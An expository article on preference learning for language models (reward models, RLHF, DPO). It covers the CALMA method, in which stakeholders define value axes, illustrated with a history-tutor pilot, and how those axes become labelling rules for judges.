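# Building preference datasets for language models from value axes defined by stakeholders

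## How language models learn from preference data

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which response someone preferred. Once a language model can write, AI developers use these datasets to adjust its behavior, such as how much it hedges, how warmly it addresses people and when it declines a request. In most preference datasets, the mark reflects overall quality. Researchers can also build a dataset around one characteristic, such as how widely a history tutor looks beyond a single country, and can let the people who use the tutor or are responsible for it decide that this characteristic matters. Such a characteristic is a value axis, and CALMA, a procedure that Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell described in July 2025, is one way to find these axes. The training methods are the same whether the marks reflect overall quality or a single value axis.

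### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, until its predictions are good. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and several unrelated calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

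Most of that change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good example responses, written by people or other models, and continue next-token training on the responses alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two years later, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million.

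Example answers show a model only what to imitate. Preference data add information about what to avoid and which of two acceptable answers is better.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair (x, y+, y−) consists of a prompt x, the preferred response y+ and the other response y−. The person who chooses y+ does not need to be able to write it.

To learn from such choices, most methods assume that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two scores determines how often judges pick one response over the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

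P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores give 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so judges should pick the higher-scoring response roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gap. The scores therefore show how responses compare with each other, but no particular score means that a response is good.

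Nobody can observe r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of token probabilities. For each pair they compute a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores y+ one point above y−, and 1.31 if it scores y+ one point below. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset.

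For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts by asking labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the unseen group. The labelers themselves agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the models could hardly have scored much higher.

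### Training the language model on the preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a source of marks. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises drift from π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π generates. It grows as π assigns more probability to text that π₀ would rarely have produced. The constant β scales the penalty. If a response has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward,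 with β = 0.1, and about 2.3 points with β = 1.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. It was trained on responses similar to those of π₀, and its scores become unreliable for responses that differ more. Without the penalty, training tends to produce text that scores well but is no better, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty also helps keep the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

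This procedure is expensive and often unstable, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to dispense with the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that rises with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

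r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y+|x) / π₀(y+|x)] − β log[π(y−|x) / π₀(y−|x)] )

This is the same as the reward model's loss, except that a response's score is replaced by how much training has raised its probability above the starting point. Each update makes y+ more likely relative to y−, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have a larger effect.

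β again governs how far the model moves. To express a reward gap of 1, the odds of y+ against y− have to grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 that is about 7, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000. (The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, since the probability of a response is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens.) A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it travel.

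DPO also has weaknesses. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, the rejected one faster, and that the effect on everything else the model might write is poorly understood. Training on pairs of nearly equal responses also seems to worsen results. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on three samples of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models had rated the responses. The results worsened as the gap between the ratings shrank. The ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the dataset's pairs. This is a concern for anyone who wants to train on a subtle quality, where near-equal pairs may be common.

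In several comparisons, reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO, but Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Preference training is now only part of what follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, takes a growing share of the computation, while preference data remain the usual tool for style and other behaviour that no program can mark right or wrong.

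### What a single label leaves open

Both losses receive the same information from each pair, namely which response won. In an invented example, a student asks a history tutor why the First World War began. Response A is three friendly paragraphs long, correctly dates the Sarajevo assassination to June 1914, and follows government decisions in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg and Berlin. Response B is four curt sentences long, wrongly dates the assassination to July, and describes events only from London's perspective. A labeler might prefer A for its correct date, tone, length or breadth of view, but the label is the same whatever the reason.

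Training cannot recover the labeler's reason for choosing A from this pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of four features (accuracy, warmth, length, breadth), and A has all four while B has none, then the reward gap between the responses is the sum of the four weights. A reward model with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on the rest predicts the labeler's choice with probability 0.73, and so does one with a weight of 1 on length and 0 on the rest. Their losses are equal, and they rank responses differently only on later prompts where the longer answer is the wrong one.

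More pairs help if the features vary separately, so that some pairs compare a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one. In ordinary datasets, the features often vary together. Length is the best-studied case. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones, reward models learn length as a proxy for quality, and RLHF then greatly amplifies the initially slight skew. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, yet the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The paper describes such a model as ordering its scores by length, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.39, but the model had a clear tendency to score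 longer responses higher.

A feature such as length can be a real reason to prefer an answer on some prompts and only a shortcut on others. Longer answers often do contain more, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of suppressing the length effect lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes how preference learning can reward attributes that predict the label without tracking quality. To separate such attributes from quality, researchers can build pairs that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for several stylistic features and found that preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations.

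Values influence preference labels in the same way that response length does. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, and the models largely reproduced the bias. The format of a preference pair does not distinguish such a bias from a preference for correct dates.

### Who chose the usual axes

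Developers tell labelers what "better" means. The best-known criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used to define an aligned AI. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely and asks for missing details. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty, including about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

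Askell and colleagues chose the three words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what the researchers wanted. They acknowledged that the criteria conflict, that people and cultures differ on what is harmful, and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for the definition.

Ouyang and colleagues used a similar framework, and their handling of conflicts between its values shows how much a developer's instructions can affect preference labels. They asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeler whose opinions hadn't changed could therefore prefer the compliant answer to a harmful request during training data collection and the refusal during the final evaluations.

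The InstructGPT paper describes in unusually plain terms whose preferences it captured. About 40 contractors did the labeling, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who were drawn from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. To save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, which hides disagreement. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, but they came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that labelers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences, and suggested that future models might adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

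By 2026, some developers had published long documents stating their target values, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's specification. To make the constitution usable as a reward, Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 break it down into separate behaviours, each with its own scoring scale, and revised the list over several passes. The final list has 329 items, including overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. About 60% of the items fall under avoiding harm and being helpful, two of the three values named in 2021.

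Scoring the items separately removes much of the ambiguity of a single label, because anyone can see which behaviours the reward favours and by how much. Someone still has to choose the items, however. Gaebler and colleagues say that their framework does not determine which priorities a model should reflect, and in their experiments the items came from a text that Anthropic wrote.

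## What a value axis is and how stakeholders define one

A value axis is a named dimension along which responses can differ and that stakeholders consider important. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system in a given setting, is affected by it or answers for its use. For a school's AI history tutor, stakeholders include pupils, parents and teachers. In CALMA, stakeholders choose the axes themselves. They talk to a system meant for one particular use, label what they notice in its answers, and agree on the qualities that matter.

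### Axes, positions and preferences

The two answers about the First World War differ in geographic breadth, since one follows decisions in four capitals and the other describes events from London. One teacher may want the broader answer, while another, whose class faces an exam on British policy, may want the narrower one. Both teachers think breadth matters in a history tutor, but they disagree about how much of it they want. Breadth is the axis, and the level each teacher wants is that teacher's position on it. A third teacher might not care about breadth and would leave it off the list of axes.

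*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sorts earlier research on public participation in AI by the same distinction. Some projects ask people where a model should stand on axes that researchers have already chosen, and others ask what the axes should be. CALMA asks only the second question.

A preference between two responses can rest on any number of axes at once. Several philosophical critics object to using preferences as a substitute for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the idea that human preferences are the basis of alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the assumptions behind that idea, the first of which is that preferences adequately represent values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the most relevant objection here, that preference data bundle values indiscriminately with other signals. Naming an axis only partly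 answers this objection, because the labeler then knows which difference to look at but the dataset still consists of preferences.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reserves the word "value" for criteria that matter to people in themselves when they choose, not as a means to something else. A value axis doesn't have to meet that standard. Pupils may want citations only so that they can check a claim, but citation is still an axis if they consider it important. Naming an axis also doesn't show that it ought to matter. An axis records what some particular people believe, and Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that developers can in practice align a system only with beliefs about value.

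Principles, rubric items and personality traits resemble axes but differ from them. A principle, such as "do not present one country's view as the whole story", prescribes what the model should do and often treats all permitted responses as equal. A rubric item is something a scorer checks in a response, such as whether an answer on 1914 mentions Vienna, and a researcher might need several items to measure one axis. A personality trait such as warmth describes how a speaker behaves across situations, whereas an axis is specific to a setting. For example, stakeholders may consider empathy essential in a tutor's account of a massacre but irrelevant in a tool that converts dates between calendars.

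### From conversations to axes

CALMA (Context-aligned Axes for Language Model Alignment) first appeared in Soni's MIT master's thesis, *Addressing Misalignment in Language Model Deployments through Context-Specific Evaluations* (2024). The thesis argues that some mismatch is inevitable because developers train models on stand-ins for human preferences from one context and then deploy the models in another. The 2025 paper describes the remedy in more detail.

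The method comes from grounded theory, which *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes as an inductive methodology common across the social sciences. Researchers build their categories from the material. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages, compare the codes, and group them into broader categories. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), an interview study of designers and developers, one interviewee said that once a language model feels like a collaborator, "it's unclear who's responsible". The initial code for this remark was "ambiguous responsibility", and its broader category was "teammate role tension".

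In CALMA, the participants themselves code their own conversations with a language model. There are four stages. During Familiarize, they learn what the system is for and how coding works. The researchers draw their teaching examples from an unrelated setting to avoid suggesting answers. During Interact, the participants talk to the model however they like about topics relevant to its intended use.

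Reflect is the coding stage. In initial (or open) coding, participants mark things the model did and label them, in their own words, with the values they see. In focused coding, they refine these labels and group the related ones. Everyone also codes a small shared set of responses so the researchers can compare reactions to the same text. One of these was a paragraph about Thanksgiving that listed the usual dishes and traced the holiday to a meal the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag in 1621. The MIT students who coded it used labels as different as "factual", "dry", "neutral but nuanced", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint".

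People find this task difficult at first. Early in the pilot, participants labelled passages "summary", "introduction" and "conclusion", which describe parts of an answer rather than values. The labels improved as Soni and colleagues revised the training, and the team now recommends testing participants' understanding before coding begins.

Discuss brings the participants together. Beforehand, each of them receives their own conversations and labels, a summary of the group's topics with a word cloud of its annotations, and an optional video on how the results fit into model training. The session then has five segments:

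1. Each participant looks back over their conversations, picks three attributes and defines them.
2. Participants explore a map of everyone's labels on an online whiteboard, where the researchers have placed labels with similar meanings close together.
3. Each participant presents their three attributes and explains how they showed up in the model's answers.
4. The group discusses the labels, agrees on a set of axes, writes the definitions, adds examples from the conversations, and ranks its top three and top five.
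5. Each participant independently rates their agreement with every group definition on a five-point scale and submits a personal ranking.

Comparing the first segment with the last should show how much the discussion changed people's minds. Soni and colleagues collected these data but report no figures from them.

They prefer dialogue to automated clustering or majority voting because participants can explain what their labels mean, and they say the process reduces researcher bias. The first reason is convincing, as the example of "bias" below shows. The second is harder to judge because the pilot didn't compare dialogue with another procedure, and researchers also shaped the material participants discussed. On the map, "balanced", "diplomatic" and "nuanced" appeared close together, and so did "biased" and "one-sided". These two clusters plausibly describe opposite ends of one axis, but the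 participants would have had to work that out themselves.

CALMA also lacks a rule for when to stop, and a group stops when its meeting ends. Its list contains what the participants could agree on in the time available and may omit other things they care about. Grounded theorists instead aim for saturation, the point at which new material no longer produces new categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* criticises earlier automated coding systems for stopping after a fixed number of rounds, and presents a system that checks for saturation while language models code thousands of records of AI agents at work.

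### The history tutor pilot

Soni and colleagues tried the procedure on a history tutor for high-school students. They chose history because it varies with context and is arguably subjective. They recruited 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 working professionals from India. All participants were proficient in English, had some experience with language models, and earned $17 an hour.

The tutor ran on two openly available models, Llama-70B and Mistral-8x7B. Its instructions described an assistant for high-school students studying history in India and limited every answer to two paragraphs. The Indian professionals were the group that matched this setting, at least by country. Their conversations covered ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir, while the MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, the American South and the Middle East.

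Everyone did the coding over video calls. Scheduling problems then reduced the groups to 6 MIT students, who held their discussion in person, and 12 Indian professionals, who held theirs online. Men were over-represented in both groups. Soni and colleagues did not try to make either group representative, and they warn against reading the axes as the preferences of any community. Few of the participants can have been direct stakeholders in an Indian school's history tutor. For a real deployment, Soni and colleagues recommend recruiting teachers, students and people from civil society.

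The MIT group settled on six axes and the Indian group on eleven.

| Group | Axis | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Cultural Context | How far an answer adds cultural context and effects on different groups to the simple facts; tells minority from majority perspectives |
| MIT | Source | Gives a diversity of sources, or says where the answer comes from |
| MIT | Empathy | How far the language shows understanding of the user's emotions and solidarity with the user's community |
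| MIT | Comprehension Level | Fits the complexity of the answer to the user's reading level |
| MIT | Localization/Geographic Breadth | Whether an answer keeps to the user's location or adds interregional and global context |
| MIT | Confidence Level | Admits gaps in its information and includes disclaimers |
| India | Inclusive | Brings in examples and perspectives for a wider or a specific audience, such as coloniser and colonised |
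| India | Fact/Power | Makes accurate, cited claims and indicates how different sources of power align |
| India | Emotion | Shows compassion towards the user and towards the subject |
| India | Complexity | How complex the answer is, on a spectrum of levels |
| India | Specificity | Uses concrete concepts and examples and leaves out no key aspect |
| India | Misleading | Should not oversimplify to the point of misinforming |
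| India | Prescriptive | Should not demand a particular way of thinking or acting |
| India | Schools of Thought | Which school of thought lies behind the answer; educators could vary it |
| India | Completeness | Covers all key aspects |
| India | Citation | Names the specific sources behind the answer |
| India | Wrong Premise/Inaccurate Information | Catches a false premise and opposes it |

The lists probably differ in length more because of how the meetings went than because of who took part. The smaller MIT group had time to write fuller definitions. The Indian group lost time to technical difficulties, and its list contains near-duplicates. The definitions of Specificity and Completeness both include covering "all key aspects of the matter at hand". The MIT participants found the discussion helpful for reaching consensus. The Indian participants were split, with some blaming the shortage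 of time and others their own inflexibility.

Soni and colleagues say that the pilot revealed priorities missing from standard benchmarks, but they don't compare the seventeen axes with a list of benchmarks. The claim looks weak for several axes, such as Confidence Level and Wrong Premise, which are close to honesty as Askell and colleagues defined it in 2021. It is stronger for Schools of Thought and Localization, which a labeler looking for generally helpful answers probably wouldn't consider.

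### "Bias", facts and citations

Neither list contains an axis called "bias", although both groups used the word repeatedly while coding. The MIT students' labels included "racially biased", "bias to slavery", "bias to natives" and "bias to British government". The Indian professionals wrote "Western bias", "authority bias", "US bias" and "potential religious bias". Soni and colleagues give no counts, but they conclude that the MIT group was mostly concerned with racial and cultural framing, and the Indian group with religion and colonialism. The groups differed in emphasis, since "colonial bias" appears in both sets of labels and the MIT students also mentioned religious bias.

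A researcher who had only counted the labels would have found that both groups cared about bias, and might have asked labelers to choose the less biased of two responses. Labelers following that instruction could reach opposite verdicts on an answer about the partition of India that treats both religious communities evenly but relies on British sources. The MIT students' focused labels also included "helpful bias" and "unhelpful bias", which suggests that at least one person did not think less bias was always better.

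The participants also disagreed about which ideas should be separate axes. In a discussion that the paper does not attribute to either group, one person proposed merging fact and citation because any factual claim should come with a source. Another wanted to know a source's political leaning as well as its credibility, and thought "fact" could cover both. A third said students need to understand the ideology behind an interpretation, and suggested combining fact with citation but keeping the school of thought separate. The final Indian list has separate axes for Fact/Power, Citation and Schools of Thought, though the definition of Fact/Power still mentions citation.

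Accurate facts and sound citations tend to go together, but they are not the same. A tutor can state the right date with no source, or cite a real book for a claim that the book does not contain. If a single axis covers both, its labels are ambiguous in the same way as overall-quality labels, though to a lesser degree. Splitting the axis avoids this, but labelers must then make more judgments and need definitions to tell the two apart.

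### What an axis specification contains

An axis specification consists of a name, a written explanation and example interactions. Soni and colleagues suggest several uses for it, including writing guidelines for human annotators, prompting LLM judges (language models that score or compare responses in place of a person) and building preference datasets for RLHF. They also propose an A/B test of the resulting models. The pilot produced the axes but did not try any of these uses or run the A/B test.

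The main gap for building preference pairs is in the examples. Each is a single passage that participants tagged with the name of the axis. There is no second passage to compare it with, and the tag doesn't show whether the passage is a good or bad instance. A reader can sometimes guess. Under Cultural Context, the MIT group tagged an answer about the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans. The answer seems to have plenty of cultural context, since it estimates the deaths at 4,000 to 8,000 and discusses the violation of Native American sovereignty.

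The examples for Source are more puzzling. One explains, without citing anything, that the term "colonialism" dates from the 16th century and that thinkers such as Immanuel Kant and Adam Smith later developed the concept. The students may have tagged it because it discusses origins, or because it should have named a source. Labelers will learn opposite lessons depending on whether they take it as a good or a bad example.

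The paper gives examples for only two axes from each group, and one of the four entries appears to contain an editing error. In the Indian examples, the definition of Schools of Thought appears under the label "Cultural Context", which is the name of an MIT axis. The passages in that entry cover scholars' varying definitions of the "Bengal Frontier" and the dispute over whether the Indo-European languages originated in India, so they match the definition rather than the label. A person reading the whole entry can correct the mistake, but a program that matches examples to axes by name would assign these passages to the wrong axis.

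The definitions also differ in how clearly they specify what participants want. Localization leaves open whether answers should stay local or go further, and Complexity and Schools of Thought leave the level to the user or the teacher. Participants want more of Source and Completeness. Misleading and Prescriptive are faults, so a high score on either is bad. Most definitions also omit when the axis applies. Empathy, for example, has an obvious meaning in an answer about famine but hardly any in an answer about the date of a treaty.

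### Eliciting rules instead of axes

Two earlier projects also asked members of the public what a chatbot should be like and produced rules or principles. The differences in method affect how much of the participants' own thinking the result reflects.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) ran eight online focus groups for Google DeepMind with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Experts first listed themes in hateful or toxic speech about each group. The researchers then used one language model to provoke another into responses on those themes, and selected dialogues they expected to be borderline. Participants rated how appropriate each chatbot response was, discussed it during a 90-minute session, and rated it again.

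Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. One participant's comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. There were 38 rules left after the researchers merged similar ones and outside experts checked the wording against the participants' statements. The researchers compared these STELA rules with the published rules for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. By their coding, between 30% and 73% of the developers' rules concerned avoiding harm, compared with 11% of the STELA rules. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the STELA rules, about 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. The choice of dialogues may have encouraged the emphasis on impartiality, since material built around stereotypes gives people a reason to ask for fairness.

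Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants neither used the chatbot nor proposed rules themselves. In CALMA, participants talk to the chatbot and name the axes. The advantage of STELA's rules is that they state a definite position. One of them requires several perspectives on social and political issues, and a clear note if one side has much stronger factual support. That is more useful to someone judging an answer about a contested famine than the name "Inclusive" alone. But Bergman and colleagues expect raters to find such rules hard to apply, because each is phrased as something a response either does or does not do.

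Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, worked with far more people and less conversation. In this project by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, 1,002 US adults proposed statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators had removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and nonsense. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

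GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates lowers the scores of statements that divide them. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in one group agrees and the other splits evenly, the score is 0.5. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public list contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as a list Anthropic had already used for its Claude models.

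They then reworded the statements for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model chooses between responses according to written principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The new form is close to an axis with a direction, where respect is the dimension and more of it is better, but it includes neither an explanation of respect nor an example of a respectful response. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

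Unlike CALMA, this project went on to train two models, which differed only in their list of principles. The model with the public list showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. These results show that public input can be used in an ordinary training process without obvious damage. They are weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

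*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The consensus score protects a small opinion group from a large one, but only if the software separates the two. With just two groups, a few dozen people who share an unusual concern will usually be counted as part of one of them, and the objection holds for those people. A CALMA discussion with six or twelve participants gives each a chance to explain an unusual concern, though a confident speaker can still dominate. Soni and colleagues suggest smaller sessions for people whom a mixed group might silence.

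### Noticing an axis from one's own position

CALMA depends on people being able to name an axis without first agreeing on their positions along it. One participant doubted this. They were relieved that the group did not have to reach political consensus among strangers, but found it hard to keep politics out, because it is "where we stand along the dimension that makes a value/quality apparent to us". On this view, someone labels an answer "American viewpoint" because they wanted a different one, and a reader who was happy with the answer would not have noticed its viewpoint.

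Other evidence supports the psychological part of this claim. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who use language models as research assistants to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks, recording responses that did not fit the situation and what they had done about them. In later workshops, the participants used these incidents to identify the values at risk, which included research integrity and sustainability. Arzberger and colleagues started with incidents because people often act on values they cannot put into words, and an answer that feels wrong can help them identify those values.

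The same study suggests, in reply, that people may discover a value through a complaint and still be able to describe it in terms that others accept. One pupil finds the tutor too focused on Europe, and another finds it strays too far from the European history in the syllabus. These are opposite complaints about the same axis, and either would be enough to name it. Once the axis has a name and a definition, a pupil who never had a complaint can recognise it too. The MIT definition of Localization shows that a group can reach neutral wording, since it leaves open whether answers should be local or global.

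The objection applies more strongly to the completeness of the list. If everyone in the group shares a position and the model's responses reflect it, nobody will object, and the axis will go unnoticed. A more varied group reduces this risk, as does having participants code a mixture of their own and other people's conversations, which Soni and colleagues suggest.

The axes participants define may also depend on the model they respond to. The pilot's tutor could write no more than two paragraphs, and three of the Indian axes (Completeness, Specificity and Misleading, which includes oversimplifying) may be partly reactions to short answers. A tutor that wrote long essays might have prompted an axis for concision. Researchers could counter this by showing participants responses that vary widely in length, tone or viewpoint, but they would then be choosing the dimensions of variation themselves,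 which CALMA is designed to avoid.

Stakeholders also agree more easily if they postpone choosing positions on the axes. Six students can agree that Cultural Context matters without agreeing on how much of it an answer about the American South needs, or on whose perspective comes first. Labelers can judge which of two answers contains more cultural context before anyone has chosen a position, but they need that position to judge which answer is better.

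## From an axis definition to a labelling rule

An axis specification records that a quality matters to stakeholders. To get preference labels from it, someone has to write a labelling rule, the instruction a judge follows to decide whether the axis applies and which of two responses is better on it. The judge may be a person or a language model. Most of the pilot's definitions are only a sentence or two long, and two careful judges could read the same definition and label the same pair in opposite ways.

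In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much a short definition helps. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group gave personal opinions, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group answered the same question as the guidelines group but had only a short definition of hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.78 for the guidelines group, 0.20 for the opinion group and 0.15 for the control group. The short definition therefore produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. A pilot axis with only a name and brief definition gives annotators about as much guidance as the control group had, although the exact figures won't apply because judging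 one post is a different task from comparing two answers.

Röttger and colleagues call labelling with detailed guidelines prescriptive, because every annotator applies the same stated belief. Descriptive labelling collects each annotator's own view, which suits research on how people differ. A dataset for training one tutor in one direction needs prescriptive labelling.

That gives whoever writes the rule a lot of power. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between who chooses a dimension and who defines it. In CALMA, the participants chose the dimensions and began to define them, but the rule's writer finishes the definitions and could replace the participants' meaning without noticing. The obvious safeguard is to take the draft rule back to the participants, who would at least have something specific to object to.

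### What the rule has to settle

According to *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), annotation guidelines define an objective, a set of labels and the rules for choosing among them. Guidelines for comparisons on a value axis require five decisions.

The rule needs to state which prompts the axis covers. The Indian group's Wrong Premise axis applies when a student asks why Napoleon won at Waterloo, but not when the student asks for the date of the battle. If the rule omits this, judges may feel obliged to pick a winner for the second question anyway and will choose on some other basis, such as length.

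A labelling rule also needs to state which end of the axis is better, and for whom. For example, a simpler response could be better for a twelve-year-old but not for that child's teacher.

The next step is to describe the levels on each axis. *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from NVIDIA, contains ratings of responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its guidelines describe a simple response as one whose vocabulary and sentence structure children can understand. A description like this is a level anchor, which ties a point on the scale to something a judge can see in the text. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place described levels between yes/no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and free-text critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number. Some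 ambiguity remains even with described levels. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, the survey cites rank correlations with human consensus of only 0.3 to 0.4.

The fourth decision is what must stay equal between the two responses. Dataset builders can match the responses on length, tone and accuracy, or they can ask judges to allow for any differences. Kirk and colleagues quote a summarisation project that took the second approach, asking how good a summary was "given it is X words long". Matching is safer because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, annotators' biases can persist even under explicit guidance.

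Finally, the rule has to define "neutral". Judges should give this answer when the axis doesn't apply to the pair or when neither response is better on it, and they should note which case they mean.

It also helps if judges note which clause of the rule decided each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) argues that a bare label can't show whether a mistake came from an unclear guideline or from an annotator who misread a clear one. An unclear clause needs rewriting, while a misreading calls for more training. In the paper's proposed method, annotators record which guidelines fit a text, and the researchers then convert those records into labels.

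### Four shapes of axis

The pilot axes differ in what "better" means, so no single sentence can serve as the rule for all of them.

| Shape | Pilot axis | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| More is better | Source | Prefers the response that identifies its sources more fully |
| Less is better | Misleading | Prefers the response that misinforms less by oversimplifying |
| The target depends on the reader | Comprehension Level | Prefers the response closer to the reader's level |
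| No better end | Schools of Thought | Records the school each response follows and prefers neither |

Even the two simple shapes need care. A response can mention "many historians" without naming one, and a careless rule for Source would reward it. Shan and Shao describe the same problem in training, where models learn to repeat a criterion's keywords without doing what it requires. The rule should therefore count only sources that a pupil could look up. The name Misleading can confuse a judge, who may pick the more misleading response when asked for the "better response on Misleading". Under the axis definition, oversimplifying is a fault only where it misinforms, so a short, accurate answer shouldn't lose.

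For Comprehension Level, let a(y) be the level of response y and t(x) the target level for prompt x. The rule is:

prefer the response with the smaller |a(y) − t(x)|

Suppose level 0 suits a young child, level 4 suits a university student, response A is at level 3, and response B is at level 1. The targets below are examples.

| Reader | Target | Distance of A | Distance of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
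| Ten-year-old | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Fifteen-year-old | 2 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Pupil in the last year of school | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |

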